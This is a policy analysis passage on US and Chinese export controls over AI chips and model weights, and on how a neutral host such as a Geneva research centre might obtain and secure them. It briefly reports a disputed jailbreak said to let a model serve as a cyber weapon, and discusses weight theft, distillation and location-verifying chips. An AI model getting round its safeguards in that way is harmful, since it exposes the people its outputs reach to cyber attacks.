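For now, a host that bought Ascend chips would need China's permission as well as that of the United States. Beijing would have to be willing to let scarce chips leave the country, and the host would depend on Huawei for spare parts, software and later generations of chips. BIS would still regard using the chips as a probable violation of US export controls. The host's banks, cloud companies and universities would have to weigh that risk if they also wanted Nvidia chips or did business in the United States.

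A state could ignore BIS if it was prepared to give up American hardware and accept possible trade penalties. Its facility would then need China's permission but, in practice, not America's. That might work for a national computer of a few thousand chips, though Huawei has yet to complete even an export of that size. It would not work for a site meant to serve both China and the United States, because American participants would still need BIS's authorisation to use the machines.

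If Huawei's 960 arrives on time and the company can export it in quantity, neutral states will have a more credible Chinese alternative when they negotiate with Washington. That alternative could win them better terms, as it may have done for Egypt, even if they keep buying American chips.

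## Who decides where model weights may be kept

A host that has chips also needs a model to run on them. A trained model consists of its weights, which are much easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, fills about one terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a copy could travel from California to Geneva in about 13 minutes without passing through a customs inspection.

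The United States has tried two ways of controlling where model weights go. It issued a general rule in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it issued an order to a single company, which took effect within hours.

### Category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control category for model weights, 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if they took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The count included operations used for later fine-tuning but not for collecting training data. BIS used operations as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures.

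BIS focused on weights because a model's design and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while new weights take thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. One leak could give a hostile group permanent use of the model, since nobody can recall the copies.

BIS treated weights more strictly than chips. Middle-tier countries had a quota for chips but none for weights. Every export of weights needed a licence unless an exception applied, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had headquarters outside the top tier.

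Companies based in the top tier could keep weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The storage site had to meet three of the security guidelines that BIS had written for validated data centres, even if it was not validated itself. BIS gave operators until January 2026 to comply with those three, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. An American developer could have kept its own model in a secure Geneva data centre, but it would have needed a licence to give a copy to a Swiss foundation in the same city.

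The control did not restrict people who used a model over a network without receiving its weights. Like BIS's definition of a frontier model, it excluded published models and closed models less capable than the best published one. BIS saw no reason for an adversary to steal a closed model weaker than one that anyone could download. This exclusion meant that the control would have covered fewer closed models as published ones improved. BIS also exempted closed versions of published models if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher.

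### A model trained in Geneva

BIS used a new version of the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over closed models above the threshold that were trained abroad on US-controlled chips. It treated the data centre as a factory, the chips as its major components and the weights as its product. If a Swiss institute had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Geneva, the weights would have been under US control because the chips were, even if no American had worked on the model. Finishing the training on uncontrolled chips would not have changed this.

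The institute could have kept the weights and run the model in Geneva without a licence for the weights, because it would not have exported or transferred them. Passing on a copy would have been harder:

| Recipient | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| University in Paris | No licence, if storage was secure |
| French company's data centre in Singapore | No licence, if storage was secure |
| Swiss company in Zurich | Licence, with presumed denial |
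| Singaporean testing institute | Licence, with presumed denial |
| Chinese university | Licence, with presumed denial |
| Everyone, through publication | No licence |

The institute might even have needed licences for some of its own staff, such as an Indian or Chinese researcher in Geneva who worked directly with the weights. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to that person's country. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in top-tier countries, but Switzerland was not one of them.

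In the strangest case, shown in the last row of the table, the institute could have released its model to the whole world, including the Chinese military, but could not have shared it confidentially with Singapore without asking BIS. More generally, a facility that wanted to study a dangerous model in private would have faced more restrictions than a start-up that posted one online. BIS defended the exemption for open models by arguing that such models help small companies and safety researchers, and that none was then known to have reached 10²⁶ operations.

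### What remains after the removal

Morrison Foerster list 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026. The claim over models trained abroad applied only to weights in that category, so it no longer has effect. A Geneva institute that trained its own closed model could now share it with Singapore without the licence that 4E091 would have required. But BIS issued the November rule without prior notice, and it could restore the control the same way.

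BIS might also control weights through chip licences. It already requires customer screening as a condition of some chip licences for China, and it could add conditions on what a buyer does with the models it trains. That would affect Singapore sooner than Switzerland, which does not need a destination licence.

For models trained in the United States, the government does not need a category at all, as it showed in June 2026.

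### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on sending the models anywhere outside the United States and on providing them to foreign persons inside it.

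Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's foreign employees and that its other models stayed available. Allies received no special treatment, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that cyber defenders in partner countries lost access too.

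The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because earlier letters concerned specific buyers.

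Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds an odd mismatch between the order, which applied to all foreigners, and the regulation Commerce cited, which covers military-intelligence users from a small group of countries, including China and Russia. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The stated concern was a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that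 exposed minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. On either account, foreign customers could lose access because of a problem with the model's safeguards, even if they had done nothing wrong.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

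In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Access and possession in US law

It is doubtful that using a model over a network counts as an export, because the user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of these answers, a method called distillation. But the US deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

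Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop a controlled cyber tool. That argument would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. Doubts about whether remote use is an export also led the House of Representatives to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

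Doubts about whether export controls cover use over the internet do not help a host that wants to hold the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself, and according to Harvard Law Review, direct access to them is probably a release. If a court decided that Swiss hospitals could use Fable 5 over the internet, Commerce could still stop Anthropic from sending a copy of the weights to Geneva.

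When Anthropic switched off its own Fable 5 service in June, a Geneva facility that already held a lawful copy of the weights could physically have kept running the model, but one that only rented access could not. The facility with the copy would have received no updates and might still have needed a licence to pass the weights to anyone else.

The government has since developed a less public way to influence releases. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models before release. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, considers the review voluntary in name only, given what happened to Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

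By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A neutral host negotiating for an American model could therefore face a restriction it could not have read in advance.

### The developer's own consent

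Even if Washington approved a transfer, the developer would have to agree to it. An export licence permits a transfer but does not require one, and the Swiss government cannot order a company in San Francisco to hand over its most valuable product. BIS observed in 2025 that developers kept their most advanced closed models to themselves.

Developers have commercial reasons to control where weights are kept, since a leaked copy would let competitors offer the same model without paying for its training. They also have safety reasons. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can find and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. If a neutral host ran the model independently, Anthropic would no longer see those attempts unless the host shared its users' records. Chinese participants might not accept an American company reading their work.

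Developers are more willing to store weights abroad when they keep control of them. BIS noted in 2025 that the weights of models below its threshold were already stored around the world, and that American companies might need to keep the weights of newer models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Reddie's claim that the weights of leading American models never leave US territory is therefore probably too broad. A developer could place a model on locked servers in Geneva and keep the power to delete it. The host state would have the servers on its territory but no more control over the model than an ordinary customer has.

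The developer's consent also depends partly on the US government's. After its promises in June, Anthropic would probably consult the government before sending its best model to a foreign institution, even if no rule required a licence.

### What secure storage would involve

An inspector could detect stolen chips by counting the servers in a neutral facility, but could not detect stolen weights this way, because copying them leaves the original in place. The operator would therefore have to prevent copying by controlling who can reach the files, which programs can read them and how much data can leave the building.

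Encryption protects a stored file, but the chips need the weights in usable form to run the model. Limiting outgoing traffic is a useful second defence because the model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to send out a terabyte, even using the whole connection. The same connection could carry 125,000 characters of plain text every second, enough for many users at once. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the facility would also need to search people and equipment.

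In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to defend against the most determined operations of the most capable states. A US–Chinese facility would need something close to that level, because each government might suspect the other of trying to steal the model. The host government would also be a suspect, so a developer would want assurance that Swiss police or intelligence officers could not seize a copy.

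These measures would make work at the site slower and more expensive. Outside researchers could not freely take files home, and some experiments need direct access to the weights. The measures would not prevent distillation, so the operator would also have to watch for users who collect very large numbers of answers.

### Open weights

If a developer refuses to let a host keep its model's weights, the host can download an open-weight model instead. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a month later it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

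The June order helped Chinese developers advertise this option. One day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it, and promoted it as available across borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June.

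Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Many customers evidently find these models good enough for the price, though they may not match the best closed models.

A lag of some months would matter little for translation, medical research or teaching. It would matter more for a centre that tested models for new dangers, because those tend to appear first in the most capable models. Such a centre would also need Anthropic to give it access to Fable 5, because testing Kimi would not show how Fable 5 behaves.

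Running an open model takes modest hardware. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, though serving many users would take more. Singapore's national supercomputing centre already has 320 H100s, so it could hold and run a model of this size without buying more chips.

China could probably stop future open-weight releases. Its regulators already require a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public in China, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Beijing also made Meta give up Manus, a company that had moved to Singapore. It would have more leverage over Moonshot, which is still based in China, if it wanted the company to keep its next model closed.

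So far, China has good reasons not to do this. An article in Lawfare compares open models to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to developing countries. The model costs almost nothing, but customers may then buy expensive Chinese hardware and services to run it. That incentive could weaken if Beijing came to see its best models as military assets.

Neither government could easily recall a model already public. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, says that published weights spread around the world within minutes. Washington would also face constitutional limits. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models.

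Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a neutral host, the obvious chokepoint is hardware, because the host can keep a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro indefinitely but will eventually have to replace the chips that run it.

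## Ways a neutral host might operate, tested against the rules of December 2026

A host with few chips has less to lose when its supplier changes the terms. Proposals for shared AI facilities range from a laboratory that would train the world's most capable models to an inspectorate that could operate with a few hundred chips.

### Proposals for shared facilities

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes one of the most ambitious proposals, a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. To take over from the existing laboratories, the consortium would need at least as much computing power as the largest of them, which now means more than a million H100-equivalents. A neutral country would therefore need a machine on the scale of Colossus 2 to host it. The paper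 sets aside whether states would accept the ban and what laws would enforce it. If Washington had already agreed to close its own frontier laboratories, the export licence for that machine would be a minor obstacle.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several plans named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the comparison in the New York Times in 2017, when he called for an international effort to teach machines to read, partly to benefit medicine. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggested a joint project on AI safety that would depend on AI companies for access to advanced models.

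The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a European version and put its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. If half of that were spent on chips at an installed cost of €40,000 per H100-equivalent, the site would have about 400,000 of them, more than a quarter as many as Colossus 2. It would be in the EU, with members from Europe and like-minded countries. Because China would be excluded, the problem of Chinese users would not arise.

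Draft treaties would limit computing instead of pooling it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would require the United States, China and other members to cap the size of training runs and move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites. Members could trade chips with each other under a tracking system but would restrict sales to outsiders, so a neutral host would have to join to keep its supply.

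Verification needs the least hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could test a developer's account of a training run by repeating small pieces of it. If a thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run were enough, the 757 H100s that BIS lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence could repeat that much in about four days.

### A 20,000-chip centre in Geneva

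A joint research centre would fall between these sizes. Suppose the United States, China and other states founded an international organisation in Geneva with a machine of 20,000 H100s. The machine would be nearly twice as large as Alps but 1.4% of the size of Colossus 2, and it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five months at 40% of peak speed. Suppose also the organisation's charter reserved a third of the machine for American users, a third for Chinese users and a third for everyone else.

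| Step | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | BIS licence, because the charter promises Chinese access | None while its rules on foreign-made goods stay suspended | Nvidia and the server maker |
| Installation | Compliance with the licence conditions | Agreement to send any state employees | Local authorities, for the building and power |
| Chinese users | BIS, through the limits in the licence | Clearance to send sensitive data abroad | Developers, for closed models |
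| Later change of use | New licence if the change takes unlicensed Chinese use above the limit | None, unless Chinese users are involved | The organisation's members |
| Repairs and new chips | Licence for any delivery that the first one does not cover | None at present | Nvidia, for parts and software |
| US–China war | Could stop supplies and bar Americans from taking part | Could recall its scientists | Switzerland, under the law of neutrality |

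The purchase needs no destination licence, because Switzerland is in group A:5, but the charter brings it under the data-centre control. That control applies when a supplier has "knowledge" that the chips will serve Chinese organisations above the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security can infer this knowledge from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A supplier might honestly fail to discover that a commercial data centre had a Chinese-owned tenant, but Nvidia could hardly claim not to know about a charter that promised Chinese users 6,667 chips, almost nine times the limit. A public facility has to publish its rules to be trusted, so Nvidia could not avoid needing a licence.

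The exporter usually applies for the licence, so the centre might have to make its case through Nvidia or a server maker. If BIS intended to refuse, it would send the applicant a letter giving its reasons. The refusal would take effect 45 days later unless the applicant persuaded BIS to change its mind.

Ownership of the chips would also matter. If the Chinese Academy of Sciences bought its own third of the machine and installed it in the same hall, BIS would treat this as a sale to a Chinese entity abroad. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption of denial for such sales. The organisation would therefore do better to buy everything itself and accept China's contribution in money.

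### Universities and international organisations as "companies"

Most of the Chinese users would probably come from universities and state institutes. It is unclear whether they count towards the limit, because BIS writes "companies" in its summary of the rule and "entity" in the background section. Law firms also differ, as Morrison Foerster writes "companies", while Wiley Rein's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, uses "entity".

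The narrow reading fits ordinary usage, since few people would call Peking University a company. American export law also has broader terms that BIS could have used. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export controls include governments and non-governmental organisations under "person", and international organisations under "foreign person". BIS's own definitions for encryption products expressly list governmental research institutions and international governmental organisations.

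The rule's purpose favours the wider reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to keep large amounts of computing power from supporting Chinese military and intelligence work, and several Chinese universities with defence programmes are already on its Entity List. BIS announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. If universities did not count, a Chinese company could try to use a university partner's account. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which covers chip sales, also uses the word "entities" throughout.

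A careful supplier would count universities until BIS says otherwise. The Swiss government or Swiss universities could ask BIS whether universities count before public comments close on 19 January 2027. They could also ask for an exemption for open research, since BIS has already exempted commercial recommender systems. That would be harder to justify, because a research cluster can run almost any program.

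The Geneva organisation would not count as Chinese on either reading, because its headquarters would be in Switzerland and China's membership would not make China its parent company. It would still be a "foreign person", so US rules would apply to the chips it bought. An international body based in China might be treated differently, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. On the wider reading, computing power provided to that body would count towards the limit even if the scientists using it were Brazilian.

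A host could use the same distinction to organise Chinese participation. A scientist who logs in from Tsinghua University is using the machine for Tsinghua. A Chinese scientist paid by the Geneva organisation and working on a programme it has chosen is arguably using the machine for the organisation, and the control does not depend on nationality. Scientists on loan from a Chinese institute would be a doubtful case, especially if the institute kept the results, because the control also covers indirect access.

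The organisation would also have to change how it shared the machine. Research centres sometimes give one team every chip for a few days. If a Chinese team got that access here, it would have about 26 times the limit, and even a short session would count.

### Changes, repairs and war

If the centre opened without Chinese users, its board would need a licence to admit them above the limit later, because a change of use also requires one. The centre could also exceed the limit without any decision by its board. If a French start-up using 1,000 of the chips sold itself to a Chinese group, its ultimate parent would be Chinese, and the centre would be over the limit from the day of the sale. Users' contracts would have to require notice of a takeover and allow the centre to close the account.

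The Geneva centre would need frequent repairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in processors and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the centre would have about 1,800 such faults a year. A restart would fix many of them, but some chips would need replacing.

BIS's May 2026 assurance that bona fide operators could keep servicing their chips would give the Geneva centre little protection. BIS issued it six months before the data-centre control, and only for operators who otherwise comply with the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, the new control also applies to related software and technology. The centre would therefore need a licence that covered spare parts, updates and servicing from the start.

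New generations of chips would be a bigger problem, because each purchase would let BIS set new terms. If the centre refused those terms and kept its old machine, it would fall behind quickly. If the largest data centres keep doubling in capacity every seven months, the capacity of 20,000 H100s will fall from 1.4% of the largest site's to about 0.04% in three years.

In a war, Washington could suspend the licence and forbid Americans to work with Chinese participants. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 already prohibits unlicensed trade with an enemy in a declared war. If Switzerland restricted the centre, the 1907 convention would require it to treat both sides alike. Nvidia would have no such duty and could stop supplying the centre. The machine could keep running for a while, but with fewer working chips each month.

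Switzerland has hosted an institution shared by enemies before. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks on both sides owned, stayed open through the Second World War with an American as president for most of it. It also accepted gold that Germany had looted, and in 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for the bank's liquidation. It survived, but it had lost the trust of the winning side by treating both sides evenly.

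### The price of a negotiated licence

The Gulf states have negotiated for far more than 20,000 chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported that the Emirates might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, or about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the conversion rate CSIS used for the old quotas.

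In return, both countries offered to invest in the United States. The Emirates had promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. These promises covered much more than chips, and the two countries may not keep them in full. The Emirates also agreed to align their national security regulations with American ones. G42 had removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments by the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Humain said it would not buy from Huawei.

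Switzerland could not match these sums, but the main obstacle to a similar deal is Chinese access. The Gulf companies obtained chips by cutting their ties with China, while the Geneva centre would ask for a licence so that Chinese scientists could use its chips. The better precedent is BIS's willingness to consider H200 sales to China, since the centre's H100s are no more powerful than H200s.

Singapore may help to set a standard for trusted data centres. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the country's cooperation on 1 December and said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. If Singapore and the United States wrote such a standard, Geneva could adopt it instead of negotiating alone. However, a standard designed to keep Chinese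 companies away from American chips might make no provision for Chinese researchers.

A licence would also be less secure than a contract, because US regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The organisation could reduce this risk by taking delivery of all its chips and several years of spare parts at once, but BIS could still object to how they were used.

### Avoiding the licence

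The centre could avoid the licence requirement by reserving 757 H100s, or 3.8% of the machine, for Chinese institutions, which would keep it under the limit. If it had 20,000 GB300s instead, the Chinese share would be 1%, because the limit does not rise as chips improve. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and the centre could do the same to make its compliance easy to check.

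Chinese researchers could do useful work with 757 H100s. At 13 chips per copy, they could run 58 copies of a trillion-weight model at once. But China would be joining an organisation that, because of a foreign regulation, gave it less than a twentieth of the main facility. Suppliers might also refuse the order, as some have reportedly refused to sell to any cloud company with Chinese tenants.

The organisation could instead avoid dividing the machine by choosing the experiments, running them with its own staff and publishing the results. No member would have an account. American and Chinese scientists would sit on the committee that chose the work. BIS might still argue that an experiment proposed by a Chinese university was computing done "for" that university, but the argument would be weak if everyone received the results at the same time.

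Using chips already in Switzerland, such as those in the Alps supercomputer, would do less to avoid the export controls, because the same limit applies to them. Their main advantage is that the centre could start work before settling its future chip supply.

A European chip design would not help much either, because the foreign direct product rule would almost certainly cover it. The centre could try to use chips below 1,600 TPP, which BIS's 2023 thresholds leave outside the controls on AI processors. It would need about 198,000 of them to match the rated performance of 20,000 H100s, and the cost of connecting and powering them would make large training runs impractical. Huawei's Ascend chips are powerful enough, but American scientists could not safely use them without BIS's authorisation.

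### Chips that report their location

BIS could more easily trust the centre with a large delivery if the chips' location could be verified. A server near Geneva would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 200 kilometres from the server, or 300 if the signal travelled at the speed of light. Beijing is about 8,200 kilometres from Geneva, so a reply from there would take at least 55 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. A thief could not shorten this delay, and would have to extract the key to make another device answer for the chip.

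US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software its customers could choose to install.

China may be less enthusiastic about location checks. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Chinese scientists would want to know that a location check could not also read their work or switch off the machine, so the centre would need to let experts from both countries examine the software.

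The check would address BIS's concern about smuggling but not about remote use, because a chip in Geneva would return the same result whether its user works for ETH Zurich or Huawei.

### A treaty agreed beforehand

The founding states could settle these questions in a treaty before building anything. The United States would promise to license a stated amount of computing power, including spare parts and later generations of chips. China would promise not to apply its rare-earth rules to the centre's suppliers or punish companies for obeying the agreed limits. Both would accept the same inspections.

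China might find a joint rule that it had helped to write easier to accept than a unilateral American one. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access.

But a treaty would not make the supply certain. The US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, and within American law a later act of Congress could override it. The president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor could abandon it more easily. China could withdraw too. The treaty would mainly make it politically harder to cut off the centre.

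The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan shows how states can give consent in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country whose normal supply has failed for political reasons can buy some of it if it meets published conditions, including IAEA inspections. The agency's director general decides, so the suppliers do not vote on each request. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the agency signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. The agency then bought uranium from French and Kazakh companies with their governments' consent.

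The IAEA's uranium bank is close to what the Geneva centre would need, with rival powers agreeing beforehand and an international body owning the stock. However, AI chips will be obsolete in ten years, while uranium in a sealed cylinder will be as useful as it is today. The bank received its first delivery in October 2019, nearly nine years after the IAEA board approved it in December 2010. A chip bank that took as long would open with equipment several generations out of date, unless the agreement specified computing power rather than particular products.

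The SESAME laboratory in Jordan shows that a founding agreement can fail to account for sanctions by a country that isn't a member. SESAME produces intense X-rays for research, and its members include Iran and Israel, which have no diplomatic relations. The United States is only an observer, but its sanctions cut Iran off from the banks it needed to pay its dues, so the laboratory had to manage without much of that money. It still opened in 2017 and has operated since.

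Diplomacy brought two hostile states into SESAME, but it did not help with a bank transfer that fell under the law of a non-member country. The Geneva treaty would have to protect dues, salaries and insurance, as well as chips, from sanctions, or let members contribute equipment and staff instead of money. SESAME survived partly because its machine did not need Iranian money every month. A centre that had to replace its chips every few years would be more exposed to missed payments.

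### Three views of dependence

A sceptic could argue that a host which depends on one rival for its chips is not neutral in any useful sense. Even without a threat from an American official, the Geneva centre's director, with a new chip order due in 18 months, would hesitate to give a Chinese team a large share of the machine or to publish results that embarrassed Washington. China would have good reason to doubt the centre's promises, having seen Anthropic cut off foreign users within hours of a government letter and BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List before any court had ruled. China could threaten to restrict rare earths, but it has no comparable hold over chips already installed in Geneva.

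This is a strong objection to a large research centre in Geneva, but a weaker one to neutral institutions in general. Austria relied on American technology and aid when it won the right to host the IAEA in 1957, and the Soviet Union joined the agency anyway. Both superpowers sat on its board, and neither had to rely only on Austria's promises. A host's dependence on another state does more harm when the host controls something scarce, such as computing time, than when it provides a building and legal protection.

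Others would say that both rivals' consent makes a host trustworthy. Swiss neutrality rests partly on the great powers' recognition of it in 1815. Neither the United States nor China would send its best scientists or models to a site that the other could turn against it, so each would want the power to stop the work. The export licence already gives the United States that power. On this view, the remedy is to give China an equal one, for instance by dividing the machine's encryption keys so that it runs only programs that both countries have approved. Each country could then stop the centre without being able to take it over.

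Equal vetoes would make the arrangement fairer but more fragile. The two governments would be most likely to use them in a crisis, when a shared source of technical facts might be most valuable. The fuel bank's method is better for routine decisions, because its members agreed on the conditions in advance and left individual cases to an official. Vetoes would make more sense for a few serious acts, such as moving a model's weights or admitting a military user.

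A third group would have a neutral host prioritise inspectors and meeting rooms over chips. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which required no Swiss computing power. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants around the world from Vienna without running a power reactor. An AI inspectorate could likewise send its staff to data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, where the chips already are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this technology, and a laboratory in Geneva could work on it.

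An inspectorate fits the present rules best, because it could probably do much of its work with fewer than 757 H100s for Chinese participants. But it would do little for scientists who lack computers, and the two governments would have to agree to inspections, which they have not done.

This option would still require some chips. If inspectors repeated part of a training run on the developer's own machines, they would have to trust the output of those machines. A small, jointly supervised cluster in Geneva would let them check the results independently, and BIS would have much less reason to refuse a few hundred chips than 20,000.
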